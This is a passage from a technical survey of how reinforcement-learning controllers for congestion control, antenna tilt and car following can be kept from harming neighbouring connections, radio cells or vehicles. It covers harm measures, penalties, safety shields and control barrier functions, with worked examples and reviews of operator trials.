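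The harm measure does not include the newcomer's own performance. Suppose a newcomer and an existing user share a link, and one of them gets 90 per cent of the capacity. A standard fairness index is 0.61 whichever one it is, but the existing user has cause to complain only if it is the newcomer.

Ware and colleagues propose that a new algorithm should harm an established algorithm's connections no more than those connections already harm one another. Such a limit is achievable, because the established algorithm already meets it, but it is difficult to choose which existing harm to use. If the limit were the worst harm that ever occurs, a new algorithm could routinely cause harm that is now rare. Comparing only identical traffic is too strict. If large transfers currently take 75 per cent of a link and leave short ones 25 per cent, this rule would prevent any new algorithm from giving short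 transfers more. Ware and colleagues prefer a *symmetric* rule, under which a connection may suffer as much harm as the same traffic would cause it under the established algorithm, or as much as it would cause that traffic.

By analogy, a trial tilt could be allowed to harm the next cell no more than the baseline controller's routine tilt changes do. The symmetric rule transfers less well, because endangering others does not make a vehicle an acceptable subject for a risky trial.

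A later paper by Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*, corrects for harm that results simply from sharing. Each existing connection should lose 25 per cent when a fourth joins three others, and 33 per cent when a third joins two. *Relative harm* subtracts this expected loss.

Short bursts of traffic resemble trial actions more closely. For these, the measure subtracts the harm that equal bursts from the established algorithm would cause. In one test, three short transfers using BBR, an algorithm developed at Google, caused a harm of 0.53 to a long transfer using the established algorithm, Cubic. Three short Cubic transfers caused a harm of 0.26, so the relative harm was 0.27. The measurement covered twice the duration of the bursts because their effects sometimes outlasted them.

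### Weighing neighbours' future welfare

Proportional loss may not reflect harm to a neighbour's ability to handle later disturbances. If a regulator holds the neighbour's voltage steady during a trial, the measured harm is zero, but the regulator may have no range left to absorb the next disturbance.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, propose adding the future welfare and agency of others to the learning agent's reward. When the agent finishes its task in state *s′*, its final reward becomes

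$$\alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_{V}P(V)\,V(s')$$

Here *r*₁ is the agent's own reward and γ is the discount factor. Each *V* is a possible value function for others, and *P*(*V*) is its probability. The *caring coefficients* are α₁, the weight of the agent's own reward, and α₂, the weight of everyone else's.

A version for agents that act at the same time shows the effect of the weights. Two simulated agents each had to build a box in a factory with only one key. The learning agent had α₁ = 1, and the other followed a fixed routine. At α₂ = 0, the learning agent left with the key and scored −24, while the other scored −123. Returning the key changed the scores to −25 and −33. This lowered the learning agent's score by one point and raised the other's by 90, so an α₂ above 1/90, or about 0.011, was enough to make the learning agent return the key. When α₂ was above 1, the learning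 agent let the other go first. The scores became −33 and −25, so the total did not change.

Large weights can produce less welcome results. In another example, an agent with a weight of 10 on a garden owner's welfare gave up 50 points to fence off the garden, which forced a third agent to take a longer route. An operator is unlikely to want a cell's controller to rearrange the surrounding network like this. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues offer a version that gives no credit for making others better off than they were at the start. However, because its baseline is the starting state, it would penalise an antenna controller for the evening slowdown.

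The proposal also requires value functions for the neighbours, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do not say how to obtain realistic ones. They note that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, which makes the weights hard to choose. For now, proportional loss is easier to apply. It can be combined with a separate measurement of spare capacity where the neighbour's ability to cope matters.

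### Combining several neighbours

Suppose the operator considers two limits for the six surrounding cells, a mean loss of 2 per cent and a loss of 5 per cent in the worst-affected cell. Three possible trials show how the limits differ:

| Effect on the six cells | Mean loss | Worst loss | 2% limit on the mean | 5% limit on the worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One loses 8%, five lose nothing | 1.3% | 8% | Pass | Fail |
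| All six lose 4% | 4% | 4% | Fail | Pass |
| One loses 8%, five gain 2% | −0.3% | 8% | Pass | Fail |

A limit on mean harm controls total harm but lets one neighbour bear most of it. It also becomes weaker as the check radius grows. If one of 40 cells lost 80 per cent of its speed and the others lost nothing, the mean loss would be only 2 per cent. Counting gains as zero raises the mean loss in the last row to 1.3 per cent, which is still within the limit.

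A worst-neighbour limit protects each cell but is more sensitive to measurement errors. Suppose the trial has no effect and each cell's measured loss has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The measured loss in a given cell will then exceed 5 per cent about 0.6 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that this happens in at least one cell is about 4 per cent with six cells and 22 per cent with 40. The operator can use both limits together, but larger areas need more precise measurements.

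The neighbour that loses most can still be better off than another. A cell that falls from 100 to 92 megabits per second loses 8 per cent, but its users still have a better connection than those in a cell at 5. *Be Considerate* includes a reward function that protects the agent with the lowest expected return, so the faster cell's loss would not count. That function suits an operator who wants to guarantee a minimum service, but not one who has promised each neighbour that trials will do little harm.

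### Penalty, multiplier or hard limit

A fixed penalty subtracts harm from the reward. If *h* is the combined harm and β a fixed weight, the controller learns from

$$r-\beta h$$

The case for a penalty is that some harm is worth accepting. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which a rule against irreversible actions would forbid because it requires breaking eggs. A penalty lets the agent break eggs when the reward is large, but still deters it from breaking a vase just to save a few steps. An operator might similarly accept a small loss in a neighbouring cell for an hour to find an antenna tilt that improves service for years.

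The drawback is that the controller will accept any harm if the gain in reward is large enough, because β only sets how much reward offsets each unit of harm. If β is 0.3 per percentage point, a harm of 8 per cent reduces the reward by 2.4 units. The controller will reject an action that causes this harm if it gains 2 units, but take it if it gains 3. A good value of β is also difficult to find on live equipment. In the 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that performed best on a score hidden from the agent. On a phone network, testing each value would expose the neighbours to more trials.

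An *adjustable multiplier* replaces β with a weight λ that changes during learning. After each batch of trials, the algorithm compares the mean measured harm h̄ with the limit *d* and updates the weight, using a step size η:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta(\bar h-d)\big)$$

With a limit of 2 per cent, a measured mean harm of 4 per cent and a step size of 0.05, the weight on harm rises by 0.1. The weight falls when the harm is below the limit. If learning settles, the weight ends up just high enough to keep the mean within the limit. The operator can therefore state the limit in percentage points and doesn't have to guess the weight.

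However, the weight rises only after harm has exceeded the limit, so neighbours are harmed while it adjusts. If a reactor takes forty minutes to warm up, the controller may make many more trials before the weight rises. The constraint usually limits average or total harm over time, so it can still allow single harmful actions.

A *hard limit* removes actions from the controller's choice. At each step *t* it may choose only from

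$$\{a:\ \hat h_i(s_t,a)\le d_i\ \text{for every neighbour } i\}$$

where ĥᵢ is the predicted harm to neighbour *i* and *d*ᵢ that neighbour's limit. This suits equipment on which a single violation is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues accept that constraints work well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid.

How well a harm limit protects a neighbour depends on how accurate the predictions of harm are. If predictions can be wrong by up to 3 percentage points, a controller with a 5 per cent limit should run only trials with a predicted harm of 2 per cent or less. This rules out some harmless trials whose results would have improved the predictions. At times, no action may meet this stricter threshold, so the controller also needs a fallback.

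For the six cells, an operator could set a hard limit of 5 per cent on the loss in each cell and use a multiplier to keep the mean loss below 2 per cent. The multiplier can respond to small, temporary losses after they occur, but the operator needs to check for larger ones before the trial.

### Who sets the limit

An operator that owns all six cells can weigh a loss in one against a gain in another. When the neighbours belong to someone else, the operator benefits from a looser limit on harm to them. Whether the limit applies to mean or worst-case harm also affects who bears the harm, but Ware and colleagues (2026) leave that choice to the operator.

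Giving this decision to a shared body is hard, as the internet shows. *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*, by Duke and Fairhurst, sets out guidelines for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. Under these guidelines, reviewers should consider whether a new algorithm could cause more harm than earlier standard ones, counting added delay and lost data as well as reduced speed. But the guidelines set almost no numerical thresholds, and the IETF cannot stop a company from deploying an algorithm without approval.

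A significant share of internet connections used Cubic before its developers submitted a draft specification in 2015, and it became a proposed standard only in 2023. BBR also spread widely without a published standard. Its first version caused sustained data loss when several connections shared a link with a small buffer, and later versions corrected this after BBR was already in use.

The guidelines are stricter about experimental algorithms, which should not be the default setting. Anyone who deploys one should measure its effects and be able to switch it off if it causes problems. Operators of neighbouring phone networks could agree on similar conditions, with a limit on harm for each network and access to each other's measurements. Without that access, the affected operator might not know about a trial.

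Other road users and electricity customers cannot negotiate with the controller's owner, so a regulator has to represent them. Existing rules, such as the permitted voltage range on a public grid, set a maximum for harm, but they were not written as an allowance for experiments. If one controller's trials use the whole margin between normal voltage and the legal maximum, an ordinary disturbance can push customers' voltage above the limit.

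## Protecting neighbouring radio cells

Research on antenna tilt offers two ways to keep a controller within the operator's limit on harm. One is to include the effect on neighbouring cells in the reward, so that the controller learns to avoid tilts that harm them. The other is to compare each proposed tilt change with a safe one before the antenna moves. The controller learns from the reward only after harm has occurred, in a simulator or on the live network. The comparison can block a harmful change the first time it is proposed, but only if it predicts the harm.

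### Counting neighbours in the reward

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Common Policy for Antenna Tilt Optimization* (Mendo et al., 2023) gives each cell its own learning agent, and all the agents share one policy. An agent changes its antenna's tilt in steps of one degree. This limits the effect of one trial, although a single degree of uptilt doubled the beam's reach in the earlier example of a 30-metre mast. The reward for each step depends on congestion and *good traffic* (the share of traffic that a cell carries under good radio conditions), both for the target cell and for the cells around it.

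The reward weights each surrounding cell by how much its coverage overlaps with the target cell's, so a cell that covers many of the same streets counts more than one that meets the target only at a corner. This works well for direct interference, which is worst where coverage overlaps, but less well for indirect harm, such as extra load that reaches a cell through a third cell.

The agents learned an initial policy in a simulator. Mendo and colleagues then tested them in 300 simulated episodes, in which the agents adjusted 183 of 273 cells. Good traffic rose by 16.3 per cent with a set of expert rules, by 27.6 per cent with agents that had no information about neighbouring cells, and by 31.6 per cent with agents that did. It rose by 32.4 per cent when the agents with neighbour information also kept learning during the test.

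These figures come from the paper's table of results. The text gives the advantage over the version without neighbour information as 70 per cent, but in the table the rise with neighbour information (31.6 per cent) is only about 14 per cent larger than the rise without it (27.6 per cent). The table does show a gap of about 70 per cent between the agents without neighbour information and the expert rules. Most of the improvement over the rules therefore came from learning, and neighbour information added a smaller amount.

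Mendo and colleagues give no separate results for individual neighbours, so their test provides little evidence about harm to each one. It also provides little evidence about exploration, because the agents took no exploratory actions during the test. Exploration therefore can't explain why the gains declined after peaking at the fourteenth step. An operator using such agents would still need a rule for when to stop.

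The reward itself does not limit a neighbour's loss. Suppose no cell is congested, and a tilt change raises the target's good traffic from 0.80 to 0.90 but lowers the neighbours' from 0.85 to 0.80. The reward is still about +13.7, which encourages the agent to make the change. Like the fixed penalty described earlier, this reward lets the target's gain offset a neighbour's loss.

A weighted mean, like a limit on mean harm, can hide a severe loss in one cell. If the weights add up to one and a neighbour with a weight of 0.1 loses 0.5, the mean falls by only 0.05.

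A reward that covers a whole network can even favour harming a cell. Illian, Khalili and colleagues (2026), in *Cells on Autopilot*, train a controller for the settings that determine which cell an idle phone chooses. In a simulator that uses data from a Brazilian operator, it outperformed conventional settings by up to 167 per cent. Its reward is a weighted sum of three terms, for total data rate, balance between cells and data rate per phone. The balance term is

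$$r^{\text{bal}}=\frac{B}{\sigma}-1$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the cells' data rates and *B* is a moving average of its past values.

A reward term that promotes fairness between cells doesn't necessarily protect them, so the designer has to check for cases where it rewards harm. As an invented example, suppose two cells have been carrying a steady 100 and 60 megabits per second, and a new setting reduces the first to 80 and leaves the second unchanged. The total falls by 12.5 per cent, but the standard deviation halves from 20 to 10, so the balance term is +1. If the number of active phones stays the same, the other two terms are no lower than −0.125. With equal weights, the reward is at least +0.25, and the controller learns to slow the faster cell without helping the slower one. In this example, a weight on balance below about 0.11 would prevent this.

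### Two live trials

In trials on two live networks, the network equipment maker Ericsson used rewards that include each cell's closest neighbours. Ericsson's own account of both trials is *AI: enhancing customer experience in a complex 5G world*, which Mendo and colleagues date to June 2021.

The first trial took place in Málaga, on the network of the Spanish operator MásMóvil. After training in a simulator, the agent adjusted antenna tilts in 127 of 267 4G cells. It made eight rounds of changes in five weeks, and no expert screened its decisions first. Ericsson reports that download speeds in busy hours rose by 12 per cent and congestion fell almost to zero, while traffic stayed similar.

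The engineers also monitored the other 140 cells, both for comparison and to calculate the rewards of cells near them. Ericsson gives no results for these cells, although any harm to neighbours would appear there. It also doesn't say which cells the 12 per cent gain covers. If it covers only the 127 adjusted cells, and all cells started with similar speeds, an average loss of 11 per cent in the others would cancel the gain. The account contains no sign of such a loss, but it doesn't include enough data to rule one out.

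Ericsson also does not report a control group (a similar area where tilts stayed the same), so other changes during the five weeks could account for part of the improvement. The agent kept learning from the live network. Ericsson says engineers can adjust how much such an agent explores, but does not say how much this one explored. The trial therefore shows that an operator let a learning controller change its network, but it does not show how much harm the exploration caused.

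In the second trial, Swisscom wanted to reduce transmit power in the Swiss canton of Ticino to make room for a new frequency band under strict radiation limits. The engineers selected 100 of the area's 163 cells for changes. The controller found the power settings entirely in an emulator, a partial copy of the live network, so the search exposed no real neighbouring cells to trial settings. The engineers then applied the chosen settings directly to the live network, where tilt optimisation followed.

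The first round reduced power by 10 per cent and raised download speeds by 12 per cent. After a second round, the total power reduction was 20 per cent, but the speed gain had shrunk to 5.5 per cent. Ericsson again gives no separate results for the cells that the engineers left unchanged.

### Comparing a change with a safe one

A *safety filter* is software between the controller and the equipment that replaces a proposed action when it predicts that the action will break a limit. Researchers working on antenna tilt often call it a *shield*. Feghhi, Aumayr and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Antenna Tilt Optimisation using Shielding and Multiple Baselines*, place one between a learning controller and a simulated network of 21 cells. The learning controller and one or more baseline controllers each propose a tilt change, and the shield sends one of these changes to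 the antenna. The learning controller then receives the result and the action actually taken, so it can also learn from the baselines' actions.

Feghhi and colleagues test two ways of choosing a proposal. The first uses a *state predictor*, a neural network that learns from past tilt changes. It takes the target cell's tilt, the proposed change and the cell's current scores for the three risks described earlier (coverage, capacity and quality), and predicts the scores after the change. The shield runs the predictor once for each proposal and chooses the one with the best predicted result.

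This choice leaves no margin for prediction error. Suppose the baseline proposes no change, with a predicted coverage risk of 0.40, and the learning controller proposes a one-degree uptilt, with a predicted risk of 0.38. If the other scores are equal, the shield allows the uptilt, even if its predictions are often wrong by 0.10. Choosing the best of several predictions also favours actions whose results the predictor overestimates. An operator could reduce both problems by requiring the predicted improvement to exceed the usual error.

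Most of the predictor's training data came from the simulator, with randomised tilts and network conditions. Feghhi and colleagues report that a predictor trained on data from a real network performed similarly well. This result supports using predictions in a shield, but records of routine operation may contain few examples of the unusual tilts that an exploring controller is likely to propose.

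The second method, called K-Shield, makes no predictions. The antenna follows a baseline with probability *k* and the learning controller otherwise. At first *k* is close to 1, and it falls as the reward improves:

$$k\leftarrow\begin{cases}\max(0,\;k-d) & \text{if } \bar R_{\text{new}}\ge \bar R_{\text{old}}\\[2pt] k & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *R̄*ₙₑᵥᵥ is the mean reward over the latest *w* episodes and *R̄*ₒₗ𝒹 the mean over the *w* episodes before them. Feghhi and colleagues settled on *d* = 0.1 and *w* = 2. With these values, a complete handover from a starting value of 1 takes ten favourable comparisons, or at least 20 episodes.

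K-Shield limits how often the learning controller acts, but not what it does. When *k* is 0.9, one decision in ten comes from the learning controller with no check on its effect. The rule for lowering *k* also compares the reward with recent rewards, not with what the baseline would have earned. If the reward only fluctuates at random, about half the comparisons will be favourable, and *k* will reach zero after about 40 episodes without any real improvement. *k* never rises again, so if the network changes and the learning controller starts to perform badly, the rule does not return control to the baseline.

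In Feghhi and colleagues' simulation, the learning controller without a shield began with a much lower reward than the baseline and a much higher risk of poor coverage. With either shield, it stayed close to the baseline early in training and often did better later. The pattern was similar for two learning algorithms. When the shield had two baselines, one of which performed worse, the state predictor could choose the better proposal at each step. This could help in a real network where a rule works well in one district and badly in another.

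The results are curves averaged over six runs and smoothed over time. Smoothing makes the trend easier to see but can hide a single bad tilt change, which is what a shield is supposed to prevent. The learning controllers also used a discount factor of zero, so they optimised only the immediate effect of each change, and harm in the next busy hour would not have affected their choices.

This kind of shield also needs at least one baseline that is already safe. Feghhi and colleagues name this requirement as the shield's main limitation.

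### Blocking actions with logical rules

Comparing rewards or risk scores does not let an engineer state that a particular condition must never occur. Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Safe RAN control*, let the engineer write such conditions in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences of states. Its operators include □, meaning "always", and ◇, meaning "eventually". The method, which they also tested on 21 simulated cells, has five steps:

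1. The engineer writes a rule, for example that coverage must always be high. Software translates it into an automaton, a diagram whose paths are the sequences of states that satisfy the rule, and makes a second automaton for the sequences that break it.
2. A learning controller trains in a simulator and records each state, action and next state.
3. The software keeps only the indicators that the rule mentions and sorts their values into bins, such as low and high. From the records, it estimates how likely each action is to lead from one combination of bins to another.
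4. It combines these estimates with the second automaton and searches for paths that break the rule.
5. When the controller runs, the shield blocks any action that has a 10 per cent chance of leading to such a path.

The third step keeps the search manageable. The simulator supplies between 15 and 45 indicators, and with five bins each, even 15 would give about 30 billion combinations, while three give only 125. But the model leaves out everything that isn't in the rule. Nikou and colleagues defer dealing with the resulting loss of accuracy to future work.

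With a rule about signal quality and coverage, the shield raised the proportion of safe states from 76 to 81.6 per cent. Total reward rose by 68.5 per cent, so the shield did not reduce performance in this test. In *Symbolic Reinforcement Learning for Safe RAN Control*, Nikou and Orlić (2021) report 639 unsafe states with the shield and 994 without it, a 36 per cent reduction.

Despite these improvements, nearly one state in five still broke the rule about quality and coverage. The 10 per cent threshold allows some of these violations. If the controller takes 20 actions that each have an independent 9 per cent chance of leading to a violation, the chance of at least one violation is about 85 per cent. Nikou and colleagues note that a lower threshold would be more conservative. It would also leave the controller fewer actions to choose from, and the estimated probabilities would still depend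 on how well the simulator matches the network.

Stating the rule correctly is also difficult. One of their rules is meant to ensure that an antenna never *overshoots*, which means that its signal reaches too far into areas that other cells serve. The printed formula contains the first of these expressions, but the English description requires the second:

$$\Diamond\,\neg\,\text{overshoot}\qquad\qquad \Box\,\neg\,\text{overshoot}$$

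The first means only that at some point the antenna will not be overshooting. An antenna could interfere with its neighbours for a month, then stop, and still satisfy it. If the software used the formula as printed, it did not enforce the part of the rule that matters most for neighbouring cells.

Sometimes every available path breaks the rule, and the engineer has to relax it. Nikou and colleagues do this by trial and error. Relaxing a rule that protects a neighbour weakens the protection when the network is least able to provide it. A shield with a baseline controller could instead switch to the baseline and leave the rule unchanged.

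### Whether a cell's own indicators reveal harm next door

Both kinds of shield evaluate a tilt change using the target cell's own indicators, so they protect neighbours only if harm to a neighbour changes those indicators. The quality indicator is the most likely to reflect such harm, but the papers differ on what it measures. Feghhi and colleagues describe it as representing interference *on* neighbouring cells, while *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* and Nikou and colleagues describe it as representing interference *from* neighbouring cells.

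Whether a shield works could depend on whether its indicator measures outgoing or incoming interference. Suppose a trial tilts the target cell's antenna up and its signal interferes with the next cell. If the indicator measures outgoing interference, the target's score gets worse and the shield can reject the trial. If it measures incoming interference, the target's score hardly changes, because the neighbours' antennas have not moved. The harm then appears in the neighbour's score, which the shield does not use.

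*Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that the indicator combines measures of overshooting and overlap, which depend on differences in signal strength between a cell and its neighbours. The indicator also depends on which phones report these differences. Suppose a phone in a neighbouring cell receives its own station's signal ten times as strongly as the target's before the trial, but only 2.5 times as strongly afterwards. If noise and other interference are negligible, the phone's highest possible data rate falls by almost half. An indicator that uses only reports from the target's own phones will miss this change, because the affected phone is connected to the neighbouring station.

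The same overlap may do little damage if the neighbouring cell is nearly empty and a lot if it is full, so even an accurate measure of overlap doesn't measure harm.

The shield can also miss harm caused by shifting load. If a downtilt moves some phones from the target cell to the next one, the target becomes less congested and its capacity score improves, even if the next cell is now overloaded. The experiments by Feghhi and colleagues could not test this because tilt did not affect the capacity score in any of them. So although suitably defined per-cell indicators can reveal some interference at a border, they are not enough to enforce a limit on a neighbour's loss.

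A more direct approach would be to predict the neighbours' indicators as well. The predictor would estimate a neighbour's next state from its current state and the target's proposed tilt change. With six neighbours and three possible actions, each decision would require 18 predictions, which takes little computation. The shield could then apply a separate limit to each neighbour. Feghhi and colleagues found that adding more indicators hardly improved their predictor, but their predictor estimated only the target's own scores, so this result isn't evidence against predicting the neighbours' indicators.

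Obtaining data that cover both sides of a border is harder. In *Cellular Network Capacity and Coverage Enhancement with MDT Data*, Skocaj, Amorosa and colleagues (2022) use measurements that ordinary phones report together with their location. Each report gives the signal strength of the phone's own cell and of up to eight others. They divide an area of about 26 square kilometres in the north of Bologna into small squares and calculate the ratio of signal to interference in each. Their agent controls nine cells. The model also includes nine "boundary" cells, whose tilts stay fixed, to account for how the agent's actions affect them.

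These measurements could reveal harm that a cell's own indicators miss, but not in time to check a live trial. Skocaj and colleagues collect them over several days and train the agent in a simulator, partly because training on the live network would need immediate feedback, which the measurements cannot provide. They say they do not address safe reinforcement learning. Their data would be more useful for building the predictor than for checking its forecasts minute by minute.

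Eller, Skocaj and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Online Mobile Network Optimization Through Digital Twin-Enhanced Monte Carlo Tree Search*, later combined trials on the network with a *digital twin*, a computer model of the network. They use the twin to find a safe baseline configuration and rule out unpromising settings, and a search algorithm then tries some of the remaining settings on the network. They report a lower risk of testing poor configurations and better results than with either the model or the trials alone, even when the twin is badly wrong. A limit for each neighbour would still have to be added separately.

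### Operator trials in 2025 and 2026

Operators now let software adjust live networks on a large scale, but not all of it uses reinforcement learning. Deutsche Telekom's *AI agents for mobile network* (2025) describes an agent that looks for upcoming public events, checks whether nearby antennas can handle the crowds and changes network settings if necessary. The agent uses Google's language model Gemini 2.5, and Deutsche Telekom does not mention reinforcement learning. Such an agent can harm neighbouring cells when it moves capacity, so it needs checks similar to those for reinforcement learning.

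Ericsson (2026) reports large trials with T-Mobile in the United States of a neural network that predicts radio conditions. The base station uses the predictions for *link adaptation*, matching how it encodes data to the quality of the connection. Download speeds rose by up to 15 per cent. Telecompaper's *Ericsson and Orange Spain complete Europe's first live AI RAN trial* describes a test of the same feature in Madrid in July 2026. Neither account mentions reinforcement learning. Link adaptation does not change antenna tilts or cell borders, so these trials provide little evidence about the kind of harm that a tilt trial causes.

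TelecomTV's *Vodafone trials its RoboRAN in Albania* (2026) describes a trial in Tirana in which a robotic arm tilts and rotates an antenna to follow demand, for example from shops during the day to homes at night. Each move takes 20 to 30 minutes. Vodafone says that the system continues to learn, but the report does not name the learning method or give results for surrounding cells. Because the moves are slow, a check for harm to neighbouring cells could stop the antenna partway, if measurements from those cells arrived quickly enough.

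In one of two large trials involving the Japanese operator KDDI, Samsung's software adjusted hundreds of 5G cells in and around Tokyo from late 2025. De Looper (2026), in *Samsung's AI RAN optimizer boosts KDDI 5G speeds up to 52%*, reports that download speeds in peak hours rose by 31 per cent on average, and by up to 52 per cent in dense urban areas. The companies took these measurements themselves, and De Looper does not say whether the software uses reinforcement learning. The companies published no figures for upload speed, delay, dropped calls or failed handovers between cells.

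De Looper warns that software rewarded for total data rate could learn to favour busy cells over quiet rural ones. This would not be visible in the published average. If half the cells gained 52 per cent, four in ten gained 15 per cent and one in ten lost 10 per cent, the average gain would still be 31 per cent.

In the other KDDI trial, in early 2026, Ericsson's software tuned uplink settings in an area with about 1,500 5G cells and 1,300 4G cells. These settings control how strongly phones transmit, and a stronger signal can interfere with reception at neighbouring stations. TelecomTV's *Ericsson and KDDI succeed in AI uplink optimisation field trial* reports average speed gains of 9.6 per cent for 4G and 3.1 per cent for 5G. The software adjusted the cells that carry most of the traffic, and the announcement gives no separate results for the other cells.

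It is uncertain whether this trial used reinforcement learning. In its May announcement, Ericsson (2026) describes the software only as "AI-driven". An Ericsson brochure says that the software's product family uses reinforcement learning and digital twins, but not whether the version KDDI tested does. Another Ericsson page calls the product a recommender that learns from neighbours, among other things.

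Two accounts of tilt software do mention reinforcement learning, but neither describes a trial dated to 2025 or 2026. Rakuten Symphony's *AI models in production* (2024) says that such software had been running on Rakuten's network in Japan for two years. The software allowed tilts to be adjusted daily, where engineers had previously adjusted them about once a week. The gains are hard to judge, because the article says in one place that spectral efficiency (the amount of data sent per unit of radio spectrum) has improved by 25 per cent and in another that it has doubled. The article describes no limit on harm to neighbouring cells and no comparison with cells whose tilts the software did not adjust.

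The other is Ericsson's current tilt product, RET Cell Shaper. Ericsson says the product accounts for the impact on neighbours and automates the whole process up to the tilt change. But it is listed as "Closed loop: No", which usually means that a person has to approve changes, so it is unclear how independently it acts. In one unnamed congested area, download speeds rose by 11 per cent. The software relieves congested cells by moving traffic to neighbours that, according to Ericsson, can take it without loss of performance. Ericsson publishes no figures for the cells that receive this traffic.

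## Filtering trial manoeuvres to protect surrounding vehicles

For a car in a lane, the gap to the car ahead, the two speeds and the available braking largely determine which accelerations are safe, so a filter can use simple mechanics. Shields for radio networks rely on learned predictions or logged data, because nobody can calculate from first principles what a new antenna tilt will do to the next cell. However, an engineer can reverse a bad tilt an hour later, while a collision is irreversible, so a vehicle filter has to check each action before the car carries it out. The driver behind is harder to account for, because the filter needs a prediction of how a person will respond.

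### The control barrier function

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, combined safety conditions and performance goals in a single optimisation, with cars in mind. They express safety through a *control barrier function*, a function *h* of the state that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. For a car that must stay at least τ seconds behind the one ahead, a suitable function is

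$$h=s-\tau v$$

where *s* is the gap and *v* the car's own speed. At 25 m/s with a 30-metre gap and τ = 1 second, *h* is 5 metres, which is the distance the car has to spare.

Checking only that *h* is positive now would be too late, because a car with one metre to spare may be closing at 10 m/s. The filter therefore limits how fast *h* may fall:

$$\dot h\ge -k\,h$$

Here *ḣ* is the rate of change of *h*, and *k* is a positive constant. With *k* = 0.5 per second and a margin of *h* = 5 metres, *h* may fall by at most 2.5 metres per second. The permitted rate shrinks with the margin and reaches zero at *h* = 0. If the condition always holds, a car that starts in a safe state stays in one.

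Among the accelerations *u* that meet the condition, the filter chooses the one nearest to the learning controller's proposal *u*ᴿᴸ:

$$\min_u\,(u-u^{RL})^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h\ge -k\,h$$

A single condition like this one requires no search. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives a formula for the answer, which is the proposed action plus a correction in the direction that raises *h*. The correction is zero if the proposed action already meets the condition.

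### One control step

Suppose the learning car drives at 25 m/s, 30 metres behind a car doing 23 m/s, with the same τ and *k* as above. One step, lasting a tenth of a second, goes as follows:

1. The sensors supply the gap and the two speeds, and the filter calculates that *h* is 5 metres.
2. The policy proposes a trial acceleration of 1.5 m/s².
3. The gap is shrinking by 2 metres per second, and accelerating at *u* increases the required distance by a further *u* metres per second. So *ḣ* = −2 − *u*. This may not be below −2.5, so *u* may be at most 0.5.
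4. The filter sends 0.5 m/s² to the engine, the nearest permitted value.
5. The learning algorithm receives the result together with the action that the car carried out. Without that information, it would attribute the effect of 0.5 to 1.5.

If the car ahead had been doing 21 m/s, the limit would have been −1.5 m/s², and the filter would have braked even if the policy had proposed a constant speed.

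Sometimes no available action satisfies the condition. With the car ahead at 15 m/s and one metre to spare, the condition requires braking at 9.5 m/s², which is more than many cars can manage. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides tests for finding such conflicts in advance in systems with linear dynamics, such as a car that responds exactly to acceleration commands.

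Real cars respond less precisely to commands. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) trains a simulated car whose action is a pedal position, from full braking to full throttle, while the car's mass, engine response and tyre grip vary. The same pedal position then produces different accelerations, so a filter that calculates in m/s² also needs an up-to-date model of the car.

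### Braking in front of an unknown driver

The condition in step 3 only sets an upper limit on acceleration. Braking always increases the learning car's own margin, so this filter would pass an emergency stop unchanged, however close the car behind is.

To see what that could do, suppose two cars travel at 25 m/s with a 20-metre gap. The lead car is the learning car, and it brakes to a stop as a trial. The driver behind reacts after one second and then brakes at 6 m/s². That driver covers 25 metres before braking and 25²/(2 × 6) ≈ 52.1 metres while braking, or 77.1 metres in total. If the lead car brakes at *a*, it stops after 625/(2*a*) metres, and the cars do not touch if

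$$20+\frac{625}{2a}\ge 77.1$$

The trial braking must therefore stay below about 5.5 m/s². This limit depends strongly on the driver's reaction time:

| Reaction time of the driver behind | Hardest safe braking by the learning car |
|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 7.01 m/s² |
| 1.0 s | 5.47 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 4.49 m/s² |
| 2.0 s | 3.75 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | 3.10 m/s² |

In the last two rows, the cars come closest while both are still moving. Comparing stopping distances alone would give 3.81 and 3.30 m/s², at which the cars would collide before they stopped.

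If the reaction time is known only to be between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds, the filter has to use a limit of 3.10 m/s², which blocks many trials that would have been harmless in front of an attentive driver. Weak braking also lowers the limit, to 3.76 m/s² for a driver who reacts in one second but brakes at only 4 m/s².

A filter that protects only the nearest follower can still allow a collision further back. Suppose a third car follows the second with the same 20-metre gap, one-second reaction time and braking of 6 m/s². When the second driver brakes at 6 m/s², the third needs a gap of 25 metres to stop in time but has only 20. A trial at 5.4 m/s² would let the second car stop in time but cause the third to hit it.

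### Adding the followers to the filter

In *Enhancing System-Level Safety in Mixed-Autonomy Platoon via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Yan and Yang (2024) define safety conditions for the learning car and every human-driven car behind it in the platoon (a line of cars in one lane). In their simulation, the learning car is third of five, so the filter covers it and the two cars behind it.

A follower's spare distance cannot go straight into the filter. Its rate of change depends on the speeds of the two cars and the follower's acceleration, but not on the learning car's current acceleration, so the condition would put no limit on the action. Zhou and colleagues solve this by subtracting the learning car's own margin. With *i* for the learning car and *j* for a follower,

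$$h_i=s_i-\tau v_i,\qquad h_j=(s_j-\tau v_j)-(s_i-\tau v_i)$$

If both functions are non-negative, the follower's spare distance is too. This rule is stricter than safety requires, because each follower must have at least as much spare distance as the learning car. For example, a driver 1.5 seconds behind the learning car breaks the rule if the learning car is 2 seconds behind the car ahead.

The learning car's condition is a hard limit. Each follower's condition contains a *slack variable* σ, which lets the filter break the condition at a cost:

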